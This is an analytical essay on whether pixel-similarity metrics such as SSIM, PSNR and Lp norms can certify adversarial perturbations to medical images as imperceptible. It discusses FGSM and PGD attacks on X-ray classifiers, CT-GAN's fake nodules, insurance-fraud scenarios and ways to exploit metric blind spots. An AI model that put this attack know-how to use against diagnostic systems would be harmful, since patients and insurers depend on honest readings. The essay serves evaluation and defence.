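# Whether pixel-similarity metrics can define imperceptible attacks on medical imaging AI

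## What counts as an imperceptible attack on a medical image

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray, CT scan, mammogram or skin photograph and outputs a finding, such as the probability that a lung has collapsed. Nearly all of it now runs on neural networks, and researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make these networks fail. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation.

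Papers on attacks against medical AI tend to call their perturbations imperceptible, usually citing a small limit on how much any pixel's value may change or a high score on a similarity measure. One such measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares an image with its original and gives identical pairs a 1. To judge whether these numbers track what a radiologist notices, we first need to specify what the radiologist must not notice and under what conditions. The attack literature defines both only loosely.

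### A chest X-ray case

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a standard image network on public chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The network classified 94.9% of the test images correctly. They then altered the test images using full knowledge of the network's internals. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. When they instead computed the alterations on a second network of the same design, the original network's accuracy fell to 15.1%.

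The authors looked at the altered images and reported in a single sentence that humans could not see the changes, but they describe no test with radiologists. The vulnerability is not limited to the networks of 2018. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a case study on 100 chest X-rays in which perturbed images led large vision-language models, which take an image and a written question together, to give confident misdiagnoses.

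In symbols, let x be the original radiograph, y the correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y while d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d is some distance between two images, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the rules allow. The usual d is the largest change to any single pixel, called the L∞ norm of the perturbation. It is one of the Lp norms, which measure the total or largest pixel change in different ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the full budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Finlayson and colleagues ran for 20 rounds, repeats such steps and, after each one, reduces any pixel change that exceeds the budget to fit within it.

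A budget can't be interpreted without its intensity scale, because nearly the same number can mean a change of about one grey level or about five, which are very different to a human eye. Finlayson and colleagues set ε at 0.02 but do not state the scale. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, 0.02 is about 5 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. If they run from −1 to 1, another common convention, it is half that. The scale is also unclear in Gabriel and Yusuf's *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026). Their one-step attack reduced a COVID-19 classifier's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% on 150 chest X-rays at ε = 0.021, which they describe as 2.1% of the full intensity range. But they had first normalised the images by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the attack worked on the normalised values,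 the real change was nearer 0.5% of the range, or a little over one grey level.

The condition on d replaces a radiologist's check that the change is unnoticeable, since a radiologist can't be part of an optimisation loop. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) defines ε as the maximum perturbation allowed "for imperceptibility", and adds that adversarial examples easily pass a manual check because they look like the clean image.

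A limit on the Lp norm of a change, or budget, can exclude subtle changes and allow noticeable ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a whole image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any Lp norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while the norm stays small. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a small enough budget guarantees invisibility. Above that size, images at the same distance from the original range from plainly different ones to ones that take a long time to tell apart from it.

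### What noticing depends on

Vision scientists measure visibility in just-noticeable differences. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, commonly half the time, and it depends on the observer, the image and the viewing conditions. A faint speckle that stands out on the smooth grey of a liver can be invisible among the ribs and vessels of a chest X-ray, because busy texture masks it. Glare on the screen hides more. DICOM, the standard for hospital image files and displays, uses just-noticeable differences to calibrate medical monitors so that equal steps in pixel value look like roughly equal steps in brightness. However, that calibration assumes a small striped test pattern on an even grey field, and lung images are much less uniform. Gilmer and colleagues add two conditions that depend only on the observer: how long the person has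 to decide, and whether they have any reason to look for a difference.

The probability of detecting a change also rises gradually with its size, along a curve called the psychometric function. The curve starts near zero for tiny changes (or near the guessing rate, if the observer has to pick one of two images) and ends near one for gross changes. The just-noticeable difference is a point that someone chose on that slope. The choice matters because attackers may well send more than one image. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting an image altered within a given perturbation budget. A fraudster who submits 50 of them has about an 8% chance of getting all 50 through, if each look is independent of the others. Someone who alters a single scan has a 95% chance with the same budget. Borji draws the curve for models as well, with accuracy falling as the perturbation grows, and objects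 that the usual definition rewards robustness only to changes that humans can't see.

Whether a change to a CT scan is visible depends on how the scan is displayed. A CT scanner stores each point as a density in Hounsfield units, over a range of roughly 4,000 values, while an ordinary screen shows 256 greys. Windowing is the choice of which stored range to spread over those greys, and radiologists change it constantly while they read. With the whole range on display, a perturbation of 8 Hounsfield units changes a point by half a grey level, which nobody could see. In a soft-tissue window about 400 units wide, the same perturbation is 5 grey levels. In the very narrow window, about 40 units wide, that a radiologist may use to look for early stroke, it is 51 grey levels, a fifth of the way from black to white. Scanner noise would hide some of that, but the perturbation measures 8 Hounsfield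 units in all three cases. Anyone who calls a change to a CT scan invisible therefore has to name the window, or show that the claim holds for every window a reader might pick.

### Three claims in one word

Even with the viewing conditions fixed, "imperceptible" can mean at least three things. *No visible difference* means that a reader who can compare the altered image with the original cannot tell them apart. *No sign of tampering* means that a reader who sees only the altered image does not suspect it. *No change in the reading* means that a doctor reaches the same diagnosis from the altered image as from the original. Authors switch between these meanings, although an attack can easily satisfy one without satisfying the others.

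In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues note that rotating an image to a carefully chosen angle can be enough to fool a modern classifier. If the image is a photograph of a benign mole, anyone who compares the rotated version with the original can see the difference. But nobody would suspect the rotated photograph on its own, because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. A doctor would also call the mole benign in either photograph.

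The software in *CT-GAN* (2019) adds fake lung nodules to CT scans or erases real ones. Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were fakes, and the attack succeeded for 99.2% of the insertions and 95.8% of the removals. When asked afterwards, the radiologists reported only one oddity, some noise near one removal. The scans showed almost no sign of tampering, but the changes were meant to alter the diagnosis, and a reader with the original scan could hardly miss an inserted nodule, which averaged 14.4 mm across. Once the radiologists knew about the attack, its success rate dropped to 70% for insertions and 90% for removals, so whether a reader finds a sign of tampering depends partly on what they have been told to expect.

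The 2018 pneumothorax study includes the opposite case. Besides adding faint noise, Finlayson and colleagues pasted a bright, obvious computed patch onto the radiographs, which again reduced accuracy to 0%. A doctor would see the patch at once and know that something was wrong, but would presumably still diagnose a pneumothorax unless the patch covered the collapsed lung.

An image can look tampered with even when nothing in it has changed. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) gave five breast-imaging specialists 100 genuine mammograms without saying whether they were genuine. Two readers accepted about 90 of them as genuine, and another accepted only 60. The images were at reduced resolution, which may have made them look odd, but the perturbation was zero.

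Doctors' readings also vary. Specialists disagree even on well-defined tasks, as Finlayson and colleagues stressed in 2018, and a doctor who sees the same borderline image twice may give a different diagnosis the second time. A count of changed diagnoses therefore means little without subtracting the changes that would have happened without an attack.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) passed each radiograph through an image generator and steered the generator until the classifier failed, rather than adding noise to the pixels. The resulting images had an average SSIM of 0.908, the best of the four attacks they compared. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease task, but for only 73.8% in the harder task with many diseases. Without repeat readings of the unaltered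 images, nobody can say how many of the changed interpretations the attack caused. Pal and colleagues write that SSIM cannot establish that diagnostic content has survived.

Some researchers deal with the ambiguity by narrowing the definition. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) reserve the term adversarial attack for changes meant to preserve what the image shows, whether healthy or diseased, and treat inserting or removing disease as a different kind of manipulation. They also consider noise the more likely threat, because editing anatomy convincingly is hard while noise of small, bounded size is "guaranteed to look realistic". That guarantee holds only if the bound is small enough. In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, FGSM left conspicuous noise across the whole radiograph. Editing has also become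 easier. In March 2026, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) publicised a study of entirely synthetic X-rays. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, the images deceived radiologists who knew that some were fake, and their accuracy on one set of synthetic chest X-rays was 62% to 78%. Such an image has no original to compare it with, so researchers can only measure whether viewers suspect it is fake.

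The original reason for limiting the size of a perturbation had more to do with how the image should be read than with whether the change was visible. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the norm limit was proposed by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy as a toy problem that would be easy to score, because one can assume that the correct label stays the same within a small enough distance of a labelled image. That argument did not involve human viewers, but much of the later security literature kept the limit and treated it as a proxy for what people can perceive. An ε small enough for one purpose may be too large for the other.

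### Who is looking

Security researchers would decide this with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and who might notice. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the constraints on the changes they can make. Some must make a change that nobody can distinguish from the starting image. Others must preserve the content, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a particular payload, such as a spam advertisement, and some face no constraint at all. The first three constraints correspond fairly closely to no visible difference, no change in the reading and no sign of tampering. Which of these applies depends on who examines the image.

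A radiologist reading alongside the AI sees the altered image but not the original. They also have the patient's notes, the AI's output, and often last year's scan. The attacker has to avoid any sign of tampering, but the altered image can differ visibly from the original because the radiologist can't compare the two.

Attack papers differ on whether a successful attack should leave the radiologist's reading unchanged. If the noise is invisible, the radiologist can read the image correctly while the AI reports the opposite. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch this kind of attack, because the AI's answer no longer matches what the image plainly shows. This argument is strong when the radiologist is attentive and the case is clear-cut. It is weaker if the radiologist tends to defer to the software, or if the software has already moved the patient down the worklist before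 anyone opens the image. It is also weaker for borderline cases, which Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to pick precisely because expert review cannot settle them. An attacker who also wants to deceive the radiologist needs the reading to change, as in the CT-GAN experiment.

**An automated insurance check that nobody watches.** In their 2019 article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that runs every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before it pays for an excision. If no human opens the file, the attacker needs none of the three claims, and a garish patch is enough. Borji argues more generally that a person cannot police the input to systems that process millions of images, so there is no reason to assume that an attacker will try to hide the attack.

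Other software may still block an attack. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each submission with the patient's earlier images and reject one taken from someone else. A perturbed image of the right patient would pass this check. Software can also look for perturbations that are meant to be invisible to people. In the experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), simple detectors separated attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUC above 98%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Gilmer and colleagues would caution that detectors do well against existing attacks, but that Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors once they could design an attack around them.

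An auditor who has the archived original can look for a visible difference, but doesn't need to if the hospital stored a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose that the hospital compute this hash at the moment of capture and store it safely. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes the hash, so the check catches an invisible perturbation as easily as a garish patch. Invisibility helps the attacker only if the auditor has to compare by eye, for instance because nobody stored a hash, or because the archive holds a compressed or reprocessed copy that would differ from the submitted file for innocent reasons. These situations are realistic enough, but most attack papers are not written with them in mind.

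An auditor who doesn't have the original image is another kind of observer. In one of the 2018 scenarios, a drug company perturbs the chest scans that decide its clinical trial, and the public later gets to inspect the images. The inspectors have no originals for comparison, but they can ask whether a scan looks doctored and whether the tumour looks as small as the software reported.

### Attackers who change nothing

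Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change any pixels. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model makes a mistake. The pneumothorax classifier was wrong on 5.1% of clean test images, so an attacker choosing from 1,000 genuine radiographs would have about 50 that it already misclassifies. A dermatologist could keep photographing a mole from different angles until the model gives the desired answer. Newer systems are also vulnerable. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) reports critical weaknesses in vision-language models on "natural adversarial" medical images. No similarity score can flag these attacks, because the submitted image is the original.

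Gilmer and colleagues doubted the standard problem in large part because, in 2018, they looked for a real product or service that an attacker could beat only with an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. In most of their cases, subtlety was helpful but not essential. It might give the attacker deniability or delay discovery, but an attacker who could not manage it would use a cruder change or a different starting image.

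The *Science* article of the following year comes closest to supplying the missing example. It describes an escalation in which fraudsters first submit images of other patients' moles, insurers respond with human audits and identity checks, and fraudsters then imperceptibly alter images of the right patient's mole. The incentives are realistic, since the article puts medical fraud at $250 billion a year, much of it through creative billing codes. It also reported, in March 2019, that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care.

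The escalation only partly answers Gilmer and colleagues. It explains why a medical fraudster might have to start from a particular patient's image, a constraint that spammers and people with stolen phones do not face. It also explains why looking suspicious would hurt the fraudster. But the auditor still does not have the original image for comparison, so the altered image only has to show no sign of tampering. The fraudster can therefore make any change that looks like normal variation, including a rotation or a slightly different exposure.

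SSIM and the other scores usually reported in attack papers are full-reference metrics, which compare an altered image with its original. An auditor with access to the archive can make that comparison, but the radiologist at the workstation, whom the word "imperceptible" usually brings to mind, has only one of the two images.

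## What SSIM and other pixel metrics calculate

Calculating a full-reference metric by hand for a few simple image changes is the easiest way to see what affects it. Except in one CT example, the images below are 512 × 512 pixels and have 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255.

### Norms and PSNR

Write δᵢ for the change at pixel i and N for the number of pixels. The Lp norm, as Sen, Zhu and colleagues define it in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), is

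‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_N|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images. As p grows, the largest change has more influence on the result, and the L∞ norm is simply the size of that change. By convention, the L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rescales it to decibels:

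PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, here 255. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Since the MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by N, PSNR and the L2 norm carry the same information once the image size and intensity scale are fixed.

| Change to the image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle: every pixel goes up or down by 2, at random | 262,144 | 524,288 | 1,024 | 2 | 42.1 dB |
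| Brightening: every pixel goes up by 2 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 1,024 | 2 | 42.1 dB |
| Patch: one 16 × 16 square goes up by 50 | 256 | 12,800 | 800 | 50 | 44.3 dB |

Speckle and brightening have the same value in every column, although speckle adds grain and brightening makes the picture very slightly lighter. The patch is the smallest change on every measure except L∞, but on an even background it would be the only one of the three that people would notice at a glance.

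None of these formulas depends on where the changed pixels are. According to Sen and colleagues, a norm could define "imperceptible" only if a single p worked for all images and each image had a threshold below which a typical observer sees no difference and above which they do. These conditions lead to the testable prediction that two changes that alter the same number of pixels by the same amount must become noticeable at the same strength, even if one is on an animal's eye and the other is scattered over the background.

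A perturbation budget also sets a minimum PSNR. If no pixel changes by more than ε grey levels, the MSE can't exceed ε², so the PSNR is at least 20 · log₁₀(255/ε). That is 42.1 dB for a budget of 2 grey levels and 30.1 dB for a budget of 8. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget, except some that are already black or white, so its PSNR is at or near this minimum and adds little information when the budget is also reported.

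### SSIM term by term

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM to get away from pixel-by-pixel error. Their software slides a small window over both images, one pixel at a time. The window is 11 pixels square, and pixels near its centre count for more, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. At each position the software calculates the mean m and variance v of the original, the mean m′ and variance v′ of the altered image, and the covariance k between the two. It then makes three comparisons:

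- luminance: (2mm′ + C1) / (m² + m′² + C1)
- contrast: (2√(vv′) + C2) / (v + v′ + C2)
- structure: (k + C2/2) / (√(vv′) + C2/2)

The luminance term is 1 when the two windows are equally bright on average, and the contrast term is 1 when their pixel values are equally spread out. The structure term is essentially the correlation coefficient. It is near 1 when light and dark fall in the same places and negative when they swap. Multiplying the three lets the √(vv′) parts cancel, which leaves the usual formula:

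SSIM = [(2mm′ + C1)(2k + C2)] / [(m² + m′² + C1)(v + v′ + C2)].

The score for the whole image is the plain average over all windows.

The constants are C1 = (0.01L)² and C2 = (0.03L)², where L is the intensity range. For an 8-bit image, L is 255, so C1 is 6.5 and C2 is 58.5. Wang and colleagues added the constants because an earlier version of the index became unstable in nearly flat areas, where its denominator was close to zero. They call the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and report that changing them hardly affected performance in their experiments.

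Subtracting SSIM's luminance term from 1 leaves (m − m′)² / (m² + m′² + C1). Subtracting the combined contrast and structure term from 1 leaves the variance of the perturbation inside the window, divided by (v + v′ + C2). SSIM is therefore still a squared error, split into a shift in average brightness, which is divided by how bright the window is, and a change in pattern, which is divided by how textured the window is. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) cites earlier work in which SSIM without its constants tracked local MSE closely, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.

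The division by brightness imitates Weber's law, which says that people notice relative rather than absolute changes in light. However, it makes the score very uneven across the grey scale. SSIM falls to 0.62 when a flat black area goes from 0 to 2, but stays at 0.9999 when a flat mid-grey area goes from 128 to 130. Even a jump from 128 to 146 scores 0.991. *Understanding SSIM* gives similar examples and notes that people generally take 0.99 or more to mean that two images are indistinguishable. Dividing by the pixel mean is a further problem in radiology because the DICOM calibration of hospital monitors already corrects for brightness, so the division corrects for it a second time.

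### What Wang and colleagues built it for

SSIM predicts how people will rate a picture's quality. Wang and colleagues contrast it with older models that were designed to predict whether an error is visible. They criticize those models partly because some distortions are clearly visible but not objectionable.

"Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity" compares five altered versions of a photograph of a boat, all with an MSE of 210, or a PSNR of 24.9 dB. Shifting the brightness of the whole picture by about 14 grey levels gave an SSIM of 0.990, while stretching the contrast gave 0.917, impulse noise 0.775, blur 0.705 and JPEG compression 0.695. The paper acknowledges that the stretched contrast is easy to see, but counts its high score as a success because a simple rescaling of the grey levels would recover nearly all of the original.

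SSIM is designed to stay high through some easily visible changes. That is sensible for judging compression software, but it means a high score cannot support a claim that two images have no visible difference. A high score is somewhat better evidence that an image shows no sign of tampering, since a slightly brighter film would hardly make a radiologist suspicious, but SSIM was not tested for that purpose either.

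The main test used 29 colour photographs, which the researchers compressed at various strengths to make 175 JPEG and 169 JPEG2000 images. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a continuous scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". The researchers controlled the viewing distance only loosely, to keep conditions natural. SSIM predicted the average ratings better than PSNR and two other models on every criterion they used.

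They also chose the compression levels so that ratings would spread evenly across the scale. This is good practice for testing a quality index, but it leaves few images near the point where damage first becomes visible. An index can rank bad, fair and good pictures almost perfectly and still fail to distinguish a change that people just notice from one they just miss. The test included no medical images or adversarial perturbations.

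### Noise in flat and textured areas

Suppose an attack adds noise to a window whose own variance is v. The noise averages zero, has variance s and is uncorrelated with the image. The mean then stays the same, so the luminance term is 1. The variance of the altered window is v + s. The covariance is still v, because the noise contributes nothing to it. Putting these into the formula gives

SSIM = (2v + C2) / (2v + s + C2).

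Noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, such as the speckle in the table, gives s = 4. In a flat area, v is zero and the score is 58.5/62.5, or 0.936. Where the image has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, v is 400 and the score is 858.5/862.5, or 0.995.

SSIM therefore includes a form of masking in the right direction, since the same noise lowers the score less in a textured area. Noise in the textured area would need a standard deviation of 7.7 grey levels, instead of 2, to lower the score there to 0.936 as well. In general, the noise that produces a given score grows in proportion to √(2v + C2). This relationship follows from the form of the formula and a constant chosen to prevent division by zero, and nobody fitted it to radiologists' perception. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula responds to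 roughly the relative change in contrast, as masking would require, but the derivation does not establish how much noise a given texture hides from a given reader.

Variance is also a crude measure of texture. A window that straddles one sharp edge between two smooth areas has a high variance, just like a window full of fine detail. In a noisy computer-generated scene in *Understanding SSIM*, the scores stay high in a wide band along every strong edge, although the noise is as strong there as elsewhere. On a noisy chest radiograph, the scores would also stay high along the borders of the heart and the diaphragm, and along the edge of a collapsed lung if the contrast was high enough.

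The mean SSIM for a given budget therefore depends on how much of the image is flat. With noise of 8 grey levels, a flat area scores 0.48 and the textured area 0.93. The black surround of a mammogram, which isn't used for diagnosis, can weigh heavily in the average. If half the pixels there rise by 2 grey levels and the rest stay black because they can't go lower, the surround scores about 0.85.

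SSIM can also be far too strict. *Understanding SSIM* describes two images that each have a fine checkerboard of plus and minus 6 grey levels, with the pattern reversed in the second image, and judges that this has little or no visual effect. For a flat area with these checkerboards, the SSIM formula gives −0.10, a worse score than for two unrelated patterns.

### A small patch in a large average

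An attack that alters only a 16 × 16 patch affects only the windows that overlap it. With windows 11 pixels wide, the affected positions form a square of 16 + 11 − 1 = 26 on each side, or 676 positions out of 262,144. Even if SSIM is zero in all of them, the mean is 0.997. If they all had the lowest possible score, which is very close to −1, the mean would be 0.995. The original software drops a 5-pixel border and so averages 252,004 windows, which makes no practical difference.

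On a CT slice 36 cm across, 16 pixels is about 11 mm, a reasonable size for a lung nodule. An average CT-GAN nodule, at 14.4 mm, would touch about 900 windows on the same slice, and the slice's mean SSIM would be at least 0.996 even if those windows scored zero. Averaging over a whole CT volume would reduce the nodule's effect further, because most slices would not contain it.

PSNR has the same weakness. In the table, the image with the bright square patch scores 44.3 dB and the one with faint speckle scores 42.1 dB, so by PSNR the patched image is closer to the original.

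In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025) degraded one MRI slice in five ways: more contrast, a change of brightness, a hole cut out of the image, random noise, and JPEG compression. PSNR was the same for all five. Neither SSIM nor LPIPS, a newer distance computed from a neural network's internal features, singled out the hole, and both gave misleading scores for the noise relative to the compression artefacts. The example is artificial, and the PSNR tie is easy to arrange because almost any kind of damage can be adjusted to reach a chosen MSE. PSNR is open to objection for the same reason, since an image with a value of, say, 35 dB could have grain or a hole in it. Breger and colleagues also found failures in real clinical images from several kinds of scan.

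Part of this problem is easy to fix. SSIM computes a map of scores, one per window, before averaging them, and Wang and colleagues mention that some applications might weight regions differently. The lowest score on the map, or the average over the lungs, would reveal a patch that the overall mean hides. However, Breger and colleagues point out that standard software returns only the mean.

### Intensity range and software

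The constants depend on L, and medical images have no obvious L. Consider soft tissue in a CT scan with a standard deviation of 12 Hounsfield units (HU), and suppose an attack adds uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10 HU. Then v = 144 and s = 100. If the researcher uses the scanner's stored range of 4,096 values, C2 is about 15,100 and

SSIM = (288 + 15,100) / (288 + 100 + 15,100) = 0.994.

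If the researcher first converts the scan to what a radiologist would see in a window 400 HU wide, C2 corresponds to only 144 and

SSIM = (288 + 144) / (288 + 100 + 144) = 0.81.

PSNR also changes, from 52 dB to 32 dB, even though the tissue and the noise are the same. *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for MRI that an SSIM above 0.9 is excellent and one below 0.8 may mean visible loss of structure. By that standard, the noisy scan is either excellent or borderline, depending on a setting that many papers don't report.

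Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, explain that this happens because a large L makes the constants dominate the formula, which pushes SSIM towards 1. They add that most such metrics were designed for 8-bit images, whereas scanners often store 16-bit or floating-point values, for which researchers typically set L to the difference between the brightest and darkest values present. The score can then depend on pixels far from the attack. In a CT slice that runs from air at −1,000 HU to bone at 1,200 HU, the noisy tissue above would score 0.979. With a metal clip at 3,071 HU anywhere in the slice, the same tissue would score 0.993.

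Studies therefore set the intensity range in different ways. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) sets L to the maximum of the whole three-dimensional scan. *ReDiff* (2026), also on MRI, rescales every image to 0–1 before scoring, which removes any overall shift in intensity. *ContiLNN* (2026) trains on CT values from −1,024 to 3,072 HU but clips them to −160 to 240 HU for evaluation, so it scores roughly what a soft-tissue display would show. This choice is the most relevant to a human reader, as long as the reader does not change the display window.

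The constants also vary. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) treats a higher SSIM as proof that an attack is less perceptible, and lists the constants as 0.01 and 0.03, without squaring them. *Deep End-to-end Adaptive k-Space Sampling, Reconstruction, and Registration for Dynamic MRI* (2024) lists the same two numbers. This may be loose notation. Used literally on images scaled from 0 to 1, they would make C2 33 times its standard value of 0.0009, and the speckle on a flat area would score 0.998 instead of 0.936. With the same constants on images scaled from 0 to 255, it would score 0.007.

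The finding that performance hardly depends on the constants holds for ranking methods, but not for judging an image by a fixed SSIM threshold. *Deep Slice Interpolation for Reducing Through-Plane Anisotropy and Noise in Head CT* (2026) scored the output of six models twice, once with the standard 0.03 in C2 and once with 0.4. The best and worst models kept their places, and only three closely matched models in the middle changed order. But the larger constant raised the mean SSIM by 0.085 to 0.093, because so many windows in a brain scan have little texture. A shift that large can determine whether an altered image scores above 0.95 and is declared imperceptibly altered.

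Software packages also differ in whether they use square or bell-shaped windows, whether they shrink the image first, and how they treat borders. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared widely used implementations of SSIM and found that its rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on one standard set of photographs. Window size also varies. *Image Thresholding* (2026) uses the 7-pixel default of a popular Python library, while *ReDiff* uses a single window covering the whole image and says this makes the score less sensitive to local texture.

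Shrinking the images before comparing them probably matters most for attacks. Venkataramanan and colleagues credit it for the better performance of the leading implementations, and the original recommendation is to reduce the shorter side to 256 pixels. Shrinking averages blocks of pixels, which cancels fine noise. For a radiograph 2,048 pixels wide, each new pixel averages 64 old ones, so the variance of independent speckle falls from 4 to about 0.06 and its SSIM score on a flat area rises from 0.936 to 0.999. That may be fair if the radiologist views the whole film from a normal distance, since the eye also blurs fine grain, but it is less fair if they zoom in, as radiologists commonly do. MS-SSIM, which combines comparisons at five image sizes, has a similar effect because it gives less weight to fine detail and more to large-scale differences, as Dohmen and colleagues note.

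### When the attack optimises the metric

In the examples so far, the score was calculated after the image had been changed. Some attacks are a harder case for the metric because they use it in the search, looking for the image that best fools the model while keeping SSIM above, say, 0.98.

When a researcher calculates SSIM only after generating an attack, the attack wasn't designed to favour perturbations to which SSIM is insensitive. If the perturbation also resembles the distortions on which people tested the metric, the score is at least some evidence about its appearance. This no longer holds when the attack is generated under an SSIM constraint, because the search favours changes that affect the model a lot and SSIM very little. It can therefore exploit any visible change to which SSIM is insensitive. Tests on ordinary noise and compression don't show how well the metric will perform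 on images selected for its mistakes.

A mean SSIM of 0.98 on a 512 × 512 image allows a score of zero in 2% of the windows. That is enough to replace a patch 62 pixels square, which is more than 4 cm across on the CT slice described above. A search that spreads its changes out could instead add noise with a standard deviation of nearly 19 grey levels in areas where the image's own standard deviation is 50. This would lower SSIM in each window by the same amount as noise with a standard deviation of 2 in a flat area. Human readers of the scans would have to judge whether the texture hides the noise.

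Wang and colleagues showed in the same way in 2004 that a bound on MSE permits very different images. They added heavy noise to an image, giving an MSE of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30, then adjusted the pixels to raise or lower SSIM while holding the MSE fixed. This produced one image with an SSIM of 0.93 and another with an SSIM of −0.54. The first preserved the local structure of the original very well, while the second had some contrasts reversed.

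*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) turned this into a general test and applied it to SSIM as well. The procedure starts from a noisy image and holds one metric constant while pushing the other as high and as low as possible. At each step, it calculates the direction that changes the second metric fastest, subtracts the part that would change the first, moves a small distance along what remains, and corrects any drift in the first metric. This produces two images with the same score on the first metric. If people can easily tell which looks better, the first metric has failed. The procedure then swaps the metrics' roles.

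Both MSE and SSIM failed. In one example, two images had the same SSIM and both had noticeable damage, but in one of them the damage was concentrated in a few places where it was extremely conspicuous. Five people, one of them an author, then compared 200 pairs made from 10 original images at 10 noise levels, with the original on view. At medium and high noise levels, they agreed much more often about which image was better when the pair had equal MSE than when it had equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better model of quality in this test. Their disagreement about the equal-SSIM pairs at high noise doesn't show that the images looked alike, because people can disagree about which of two images is worse even when the images look quite different.

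The same experiment also supports small budgets, because a metric's blind spots are harmless if the constraint leaves too little room to exploit them. When the starting noise had an MSE of 4, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, people did no better than chance on any kind of pair, and Wang and Simoncelli describe the optimised images as visually indistinguishable.

I would not conclude from this that the changes are imperceptible in every image with an MSE of 4. Wang and Simoncelli warn that their search can get stuck, so a negative result may mean little.

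An MSE of 4 on a 512 × 512 image also permits a 16 × 16 square that is 64 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, which anyone would see on an even background. Comparing MSE with SSIM is a poor way to detect the square, because both metrics average over the whole image and score it well. An L∞ limit below 64 grey levels rules it out, because it caps the change to any single pixel. Combining an L∞ limit with an SSIM limit is therefore safer than using either alone, although a search for attacks can still exploit weaknesses the two share.

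Ma and colleagues, in *Group MAD Competition*, extended the method to 16 quality models. They searched 94,880 distorted photographs for the pairs that would test the models hardest, instead of synthesising images. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, compared metrics as targets for optimisation and warned that heavy use of the same rated datasets risks overfitting metrics to them.

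A metric can also be used to choose an attack's settings, which falls between reporting the metric and optimising it directly. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) tries a range of settings for each attack and keeps the one with the best imperceptibility scores on its 1,000 evaluation images. Choosing one setting leaves far less room to exploit a metric than adjusting every pixel does, but the scores have still been selected for being the best. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) measures its attacked images afterwards. It finds a median SSIM of 0.978 and PSNR of 43.8 dB among the successful ones at its smaller budget, and states that a claim about human perception would need a separate evaluation.

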